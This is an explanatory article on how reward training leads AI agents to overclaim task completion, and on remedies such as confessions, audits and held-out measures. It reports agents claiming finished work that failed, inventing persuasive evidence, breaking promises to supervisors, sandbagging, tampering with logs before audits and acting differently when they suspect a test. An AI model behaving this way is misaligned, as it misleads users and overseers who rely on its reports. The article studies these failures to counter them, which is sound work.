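Ben, the programmer who approves every request without reading it, does limited harm while the company only counts his approvals. If the company trains its next agent to win approvals like his, the agent will learn from someone who never checks its work. Developers face a milder version of this problem whenever they use a communication score as a reward.

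### How a measure fails as a reward

Agents get much of their training through reinforcement learning. A model attempts a task many times, a grader scores each attempt, and the training process makes whatever led to the high scores more likely. The grader may be a person, another AI or an automatic test. With work reports, the process can go wrong like this:

1. An agent attempts a job and writes a report, but it doesn't always finish the job.
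2. The grader reads the report in a minute. Checking the work would take an hour, so the score depends mainly on the report.
3. Among the unfinished attempts, those whose reports sound complete score higher than those that admit a gap.
4. Training strengthens the habits behind the high scores, such as leaving skipped steps out of the report.
5. The next round of attempts contains more reports of this kind, and the grader rewards them again.

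Suppose an agent makes 100 attempts at a hard job and finishes 40. Before training, it claims completion in those 40 attempts and 15 others, and admits a gap in the remaining 45. Its claims of completion are right 73 percent of the time (40 of 55), which makes them useful to a reader. Training turns 30 of the admissions into claims of completion. The agent now claims completion 85 times but still finishes only 40 jobs, so its claims are right 47 percent of the time. The numbers are invented, but the pattern is common and is known as Goodhart's law, by which a measure becomes less reliable once people make it a target.

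These steps don't require the agent to intend to deceive anyone. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) likewise applies the label "cheating" to models without necessarily implying deceptive intent, but it warns that cheating could mislead users on tasks where success is hard to verify.

The same result could occur even if no grader rewarded a false report. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* points out that if training tasks are easy enough for the agent to finish every time, finishing the work and reporting it finished always earn the same reward. An agent that has learned only to report completion then looks like one that has learned to complete the work. The difference appears later, on long and tedious jobs where finishing takes a lot of effort and claiming to have finished still takes little. The paper did not test whether either process caused the false reports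 it found.

### Training on human approval: a 2024 experiment

Much of the early evidence comes from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, a reward model learns to predict which answers people will prefer, and the main model learns to give answers that the reward model scores highly. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) asked whether this training makes wrong answers harder for people to catch.

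The researchers trained two small models, one to answer questions about long passages and one to solve programming problems. To imitate hurried human checking, they rewarded programs for passing the two simplest tests for each problem. For the passages, they tried two reward models, one trained on judgments of similar answers and one on general preferences between chatbot answers. They hired 35 experienced readers and 10 students with programming experience to judge answers from before and after training, without telling them which was which. The readers had three minutes for each question, and the programmers had ten.

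| | Passages, specific reward | Passages, general reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in human approval | 6.0 points | 9.4 points | 14.3 points |
| Human judgments that were wrong | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong answers that people accepted | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' accuracy barely improved. Each passage question had only two possible answers, so the readers who were wrong 58.5 percent of the time did worse than random guessing. The programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them, so they were not making less effort.

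The trained model's false arguments were more consistent, and its invented evidence was more convincing. In one case, a reader cited its made-up statistics as a reason to agree. Its wrong programs were harder to read and often passed every test the evaluators wrote. When Wen and colleagues trained on true correctness instead, the model misled people far less often when it was wrong.

They also tried a detector that reads a model's internal activity. It had worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code, but it did little better than guessing on these models. A search for signs of deliberate sabotage may therefore miss misleading answers that arise as a side effect of training.

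A later replication by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, casts doubt on how far the passage results apply to ordinary training. They found that the original training code cut passages of about 5,000 tokens (word fragments) to fewer than 500. They estimate that this left too little information to answer 86 to 88 percent of the questions. The reward model was not given the passage at all, so it could only judge how convincing an argument sounded. When they used a newer model and gave the full passage to both that model and the reward model, training raised accuracy from 49 to 72 percent.

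The replication did not repeat the human study and covered only the general reward for passages. The programming result still stands, but Chandna and colleagues found that the code also cut off about a third of the programming problems and limited the length of answers, which might have encouraged dense, unreadable programs. They do not dispute that optimizing for human feedback gives models an incentive to mislead people.

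The 2024 numbers are therefore a poor estimate of what normal RLHF does, but the flaw in the experiment illustrates the mechanism. The grader rewarded persuasion because, without the passage, it had nothing else to judge by. Someone who scores an agent's report without seeing the log is in a similar position, and giving that person better information may matter more than asking them to try harder.

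### Models that follow the grader

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested how much a model's honesty depends on what it thinks will earn a reward. They trained two copies of the same model on different sets of invented documents. One set described a grader that rewards finishing the task and an OpenAI leadership that wants honesty. The other set swapped the two preferences. Any difference in how the copies then behaved would show whose wishes the model followed.

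The researchers tested an early and a late version of OpenAI's o3 model, saved during a training run that focused on capabilities. Each version had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, and then got a coding task that it could complete by breaking the promise.

| Runs in which the model broke its promise | Grader said to reward completion | Grader said to reward honesty |
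|---|---|---|
| Early version | 40% | 24% |
| Late version | 87% | 9% |

With more training, the model's honesty came to depend much more on what it believed about the grader. When the documents described a grader that rewarded honesty, the late version kept its promise more often than the early one. A similar pattern appeared in a second test, in which the model could falsify a report to regulators.

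The researchers also used harmless preferences about coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, the model increasingly sided with the grader as training went on, while its choices between other authorities changed comparatively little. The increase was weaker or uncertain on some sets. In a separate comparison, a version of the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b that had learned to cheat on tests shifted toward the grader's preferences by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model.

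The o3 versions had received no safety training, so the promise-breaking rates don't describe the o3 that people used. The documents also described situations much like the promise test, which probably made it easier for the models to apply what they had learned. Still, the results give a specific reason to distrust a good honesty score. A model may write accurate reports because it expects someone to grade their accuracy, and the score doesn't measure what it would write if it didn't expect that.

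### Agents that pursue apparent success

In *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (Redwood Research, 2026), Ryan Greenblatt argues that in daily work, AI agents seek "apparent success", trying to look as if they have done well, sometimes at the expense of doing the work. He attributes this mainly to training on tasks that graders find hard to check. He suspects the behavior comes from learned habits and motivated reasoning rather than a coherent plan to deceive.

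In one of Greenblatt's examples, an agent ran a script to set up some new machines. The script failed and printed errors, but the agent reported that the job was done. In another, an agent built a set of test questions that accidentally gave away part of the answer. When asked to show some of the data, it displayed a neat sample without mentioning the flaw, but it identified the flaw immediately when asked whether there were any problems. More generally, Greenblatt found that agents that had implied they were finished would usually admit they weren't if he asked whether they had followed all the instructions.

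That suggests a cheap check, though only for users who think to ask.

This is one user's account, drawn mostly from work with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 on unusually hard jobs, often unsupervised. Both models are now several releases old, and Greenblatt gave a 70 percent chance that these particular problems would greatly diminish within a year. However, other evidence from 2026 supports his account. *Your AI agent reports 80% task completion. It fabricated it* quotes a May report by METR, which evaluated agents from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR found that agents often presented their accomplishments in "much more misleading ways than we expect humans would". On tasks that would take a person eight hours, at least 16 percent of the successful runs involved cheating. Cheating was concentrated in METR's hardest tasks, as one would expect if agents try to appear successful when they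 cannot succeed.

Qwen-AgentWorld is a purer example because the model had no work of its own to exaggerate. It was a simulator that predicted what a computer would display if an agent ran a command, and another AI judged its predictions. According to Yang and colleagues, the simulator learned to include assurances of success or restatements of the judging criteria in its predicted output. Its scores rose, but its predictions became no more accurate. An agent that practiced in such a simulator could also wrongly learn that its commands worked when they would have failed on a real machine.

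Judges can resist some flattery of this kind. Yang and colleagues cite an experiment in which fixed persuasive answers, written without information about the task, beat a rival's answers less than 1 percent of the time. Answers structured to exploit the judge did much better. Training is good at finding such structures because it tries many variations and keeps those that score well.

### When a model recognizes a test

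Test recognition means that a model infers that someone is probably evaluating it. Clues might include an implausible company name, a conveniently placed secret or a familiar kind of dilemma. Recognition can undermine a test of honesty, though not a test of arithmetic, because the model may do what it predicts the evaluator wants.

Suppose an agent misreports its work 2 percent of the time when it suspects a test and 20 percent of the time when it doesn't. If it suspects a test in 90 percent of the evaluator's scenarios, the evaluator will measure a misreporting rate of 3.8 percent:

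(0.90 × 2%) + (0.10 × 20%) = 3.8%

If the AI suspects a test in only 10 percent of ordinary jobs, its users will experience a rate of 18.2 percent. That is almost five times the rate the evaluator measured, even though the evaluator counted everything correctly.

These rates are invented, but the high level of suspicion is realistic. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), the UK AI Security Institute reported that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 percent of cases. Anthropic found that this suspicion appeared to shape a choice in 43 percent of audits, which is closer to what matters for honesty than whether the model considered the possibility. Anthropic rated the risk of unsafe high-stakes behavior from the model as low, but Help Net Security reports that the company also said such suspicion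 makes real-world behavior harder to predict.

These figures aren't enough to calculate the size of the error, because they don't include the rate of misreporting when the model suspects nothing. The error could also make the model look worse than it is, since it might misreport more often in a situation it believes is fake, where no real user would be harmed.

Evaluators can look for suspicion in a model's written reasoning, but a model may not write it down. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that in about 5 percent of sampled training episodes, Claude Opus 4.8 showed internal signs of awareness of a grader, even though neither the prompt nor the model mentioned grading. They also show models recognizing tests of this tendency. One model concluded that it should side with users against the grader because graders would reward that choice, and it appeared to pass the test.

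This is why the researchers changed the model's beliefs through training documents instead of stating the grader's preferences in the prompt. This makes the test harder to recognize, but it requires training the model, which most companies that buy an agent can't do. They can at least test agents on copies of real past jobs, which are less likely to look staged.

### Rewarding a separate confession

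One way to remove the reward for a false report is to ask the model for a second account and score that account only for honesty. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a method in which the model first answers the user. A system message then prompts it to write a confession, in which it lists the instructions it should have followed, judges whether it followed each one, and notes any uncertainties. A separate judge scores the confession. Admitting to a shortcut doesn't reduce the reward for the original answer, so a model that cheated can keep that reward and earn another for admitting it.

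Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* why they expect training to favor honest confessions. Suppose an agent has a 10 percent chance of solving a programming problem and a 50 percent chance of fooling the grader. Cheating is then more likely to be rewarded. When the agent is asked to confess, it might again have a 50 percent chance of fooling the judge by denying that it cheated. But it can easily explain how it cheated and point to the evidence, so confessing is more likely to be rewarded than denying if the judge accepts honest confessions more than half the time.

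They tested this with a deliberately weak judge. The model had to write sentences with a set number of words, and the judge was bad at counting. The model learned to put "(12)" after a sentence that did not have 12 words, which fooled the judge. The same judge also scored the model's confessions, but they became more accurate during training, until the model admitted nearly all of its failures.

In tests designed to provoke misbehavior, a version of GPT-5 Thinking trained this way broke an instruction and failed to confess in an average of 4.4 percent of all cases. The share of violations it failed to confess would be higher, at about 18 percent if it broke an instruction in a quarter of cases.

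In a follow-up with improved training, Barak and colleagues found that the model more often stated outright that its bad behavior had made it fail an objective. Results got worse on a test of sandbagging (deliberately performing below one's ability). The model admitted to giving wrong answers but often didn't say that it had done so to avoid a rule against deploying high-scoring models. An overseer would learn that the answers were wrong but not why the model gave them, which is more important.

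The argument for honesty also depends on the offense being easy to explain and prove. If the judge would discover a subtle shortcut only 2 percent of the time, but would misunderstand an honest, complicated explanation of it 10 percent of the time, then denying the shortcut succeeds 98 percent of the time and confessing it only 90 percent. A model could also appear frank by listing several trivial faults while omitting the serious one. Developers can equip the judge better and penalize serious omissions heavily, but the judge still has to recognize what is missing.

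OpenAI reports that most missed confessions came from confusion. This is reassuring about the model's intentions but less reassuring for its human partner, because an agent that is mistaken about what it did doesn't know it has something to confess.

Confessions also leave the original report unchanged. A user benefits only if someone requests the confession and acts on it, and the user then relies on the accuracy of the confession instead of the report. The separation between confessions and reward could also fail. If a company compares several models and releases the one that confesses to the fewest faults, it favors models that hide their faults as well as models that behave well, even though no confession reduced a model's reward.

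### Paying for admitted gaps

A more direct remedy is to score the ordinary report higher when the AI admits a problem in it. Suppose a grader gives 1 point when it accepts a claim that the work is complete, 0.3 when the AI admits a gap, and 0 when it catches a false claim. If the grader catches 20 percent of false claims, a false claim earns an average of 0.8 points, while an admission earns 0.3. The developer can make admitting the gap score higher on average than a false claim by raising the reward for an admission to 0.85.

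Giving an agent more credit for admitting failure reduces its incentive to try. An agent with a 40 percent chance of finishing a job worth 1 point gains an average of 0.28 points by trying when admitting failure is worth 0.3, because 0.4 × (1 − 0.3) = 0.28. When admitting failure is worth 0.85, trying gains only 0.06 points. If long runs also carry a penalty, the agent may learn to stop early and admit failure. The developer then needs a measure of effort, such as time spent or files opened, which the agent can also inflate.

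OpenAI has tried a version of this remedy. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* notes that the company blamed o3's false claims about its own actions on graders that rewarded attempts for looking successful. OpenAI then trained on impossible tasks and rewarded models for admitting failure. The GPT-5.6 models came out after that change, yet in OverclaimBench, 93.6 percent of their reports on incomplete reviews were misleading.

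The remedy may still have helped, but nobody has published results for the same models without it. Training against one kind of dishonesty evidently can't be relied on to fix another. OverclaimBench uses jobs that are long but possible, and a model could learn to admit that a tool is broken without learning to admit that it skipped 80 files. The same paper cites research on models that had learned to cheat in coding tasks. Standard safety training removed the resulting misbehavior in chat-like tests but not in agent work.

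### Reviewers and random audits

If the grader is easy to fool, developers can add a second one. Greenblatt tried this with his agents, but each new requirement produced another claim to verify. He first gave them a checklist to complete before stopping, and they skipped steps. He then had the software keep an agent working until it printed a statement that it had completed the whole checklist, and agents sometimes printed the statement without having done so.

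AI reviewers helped more, but the agents' write-ups sometimes persuaded them too. In his experience, the link between reviewers' ratings and real progress could be surprisingly weak, partly because runs that cheated accomplished less but looked better. Reviewers did best when he told them exactly what kind of cheating to look for, which is little help with new kinds.

An audit avoids persuasion by checking the report against an independent log. Full checks are expensive, but a developer can check a random sample and penalize false claims heavily. If q is the share of reports that get a full check, a is the reward for an admission, and P is the penalty for a false claim that an audit catches, honesty pays when:

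q > (1 − a) ÷ (1 + P)

Suppose every false claim earns 1 point unless an audit exposes it, an admission earns 0.3 points, and audits never miss a false claim. If there is no penalty for being caught, the developer must audit more than 70 percent of reports for admissions to score higher on average than false claims. With a penalty of 6 points, auditing more than 10 percent is enough.

A penalty that large makes mistakes in the audit a serious problem. If a checker marks some true claims as false, the agent may learn to avoid definite claims and write only that it "worked through" the files. The developer could penalize vagueness too, but would then need a way to measure it. Yang and colleagues suggest that an AI detector, FaithDetector, could inform training feedback. Such a detector would make it practical to audit every report, but training the agent to pass it would favor whatever false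 claims it tends to miss.

Audits can give agents a reason to interfere with the evidence. In the Hugging Face incident, agents that expected a scorer to inspect their records tried out ways to tamper with those records. An auditor should therefore check the actual result as well as a protected log.

### Keeping some measures out of training

A developer can train an AI on one set of measures and hold back another to see whether it also becomes more honest where it wasn't rewarded. For example, the developer might reward a coding agent for accurate reports about tests and privately check its reports about which files it read. If both kinds of report become more accurate, the agent has probably learned something general, but if only the reports about tests do, it has probably learned to pass that check.

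OverclaimBench's developers do not publish its files or planted defects, because future models could train on them. They plan to share them only with vetted researchers who agree not to use them for training. As a result, fewer outsiders can look for mistakes in the test.

A measure held out of training can still influence which model a company releases. Greenblatt argues that AI companies steadily improve their scores on the limited measures of alignment they have, so better scores are uncertain evidence about jobs those measures don't cover. Chance alone can produce an apparent improvement. Suppose a company trains ten versions of an agent, all of which misreport their work 20 percent of the time, and checks 100 reports from each. The best of the ten will typically show a rate of about 14 percent. If the company releases that version and publishes its score, customers will expect nearly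 a third fewer false reports than they will get.

The company can correct this by testing the chosen version again on new jobs. Those jobs provide a fair test only the first time, because developers who keep adjusting the agent until it passes are training on them.
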